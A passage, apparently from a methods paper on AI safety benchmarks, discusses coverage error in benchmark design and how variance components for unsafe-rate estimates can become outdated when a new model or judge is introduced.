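A benchmark can give a precise score and still leave out an important hazard. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark without coded hate speech. Survey researchers call this coverage error, and adding more prompts of the existing kinds does not reduce it. It is probably common in safety benchmarks. Yu and colleagues found that, of 210 safety benchmarks, 170 test mainly for known risks with predetermined prompts, 143 rely on single-turn exchanges, and only 72 come with a statement of which risks they leave out.

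Variance components can also become outdated. A new model may have a different unsafe rate or fail on different requests, and an update to the judge can change both the labels and the judge's errors. As a quick check, the components for one reply should add up to approximately p(1 − p), where p is the new model's unsafe rate. The components in the model statement add up to 0.0904, which fits a rate of 10% but would greatly overstate the error for a model with a rate of 2%.

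The components may no longer apply to a new model even if the total matches, because the new model may be less sensitive to requests and more sensitive to styles. Evaluators can check this by running a small pilot with repeated replies and several styles on each new model, and again whenever the judge changes.
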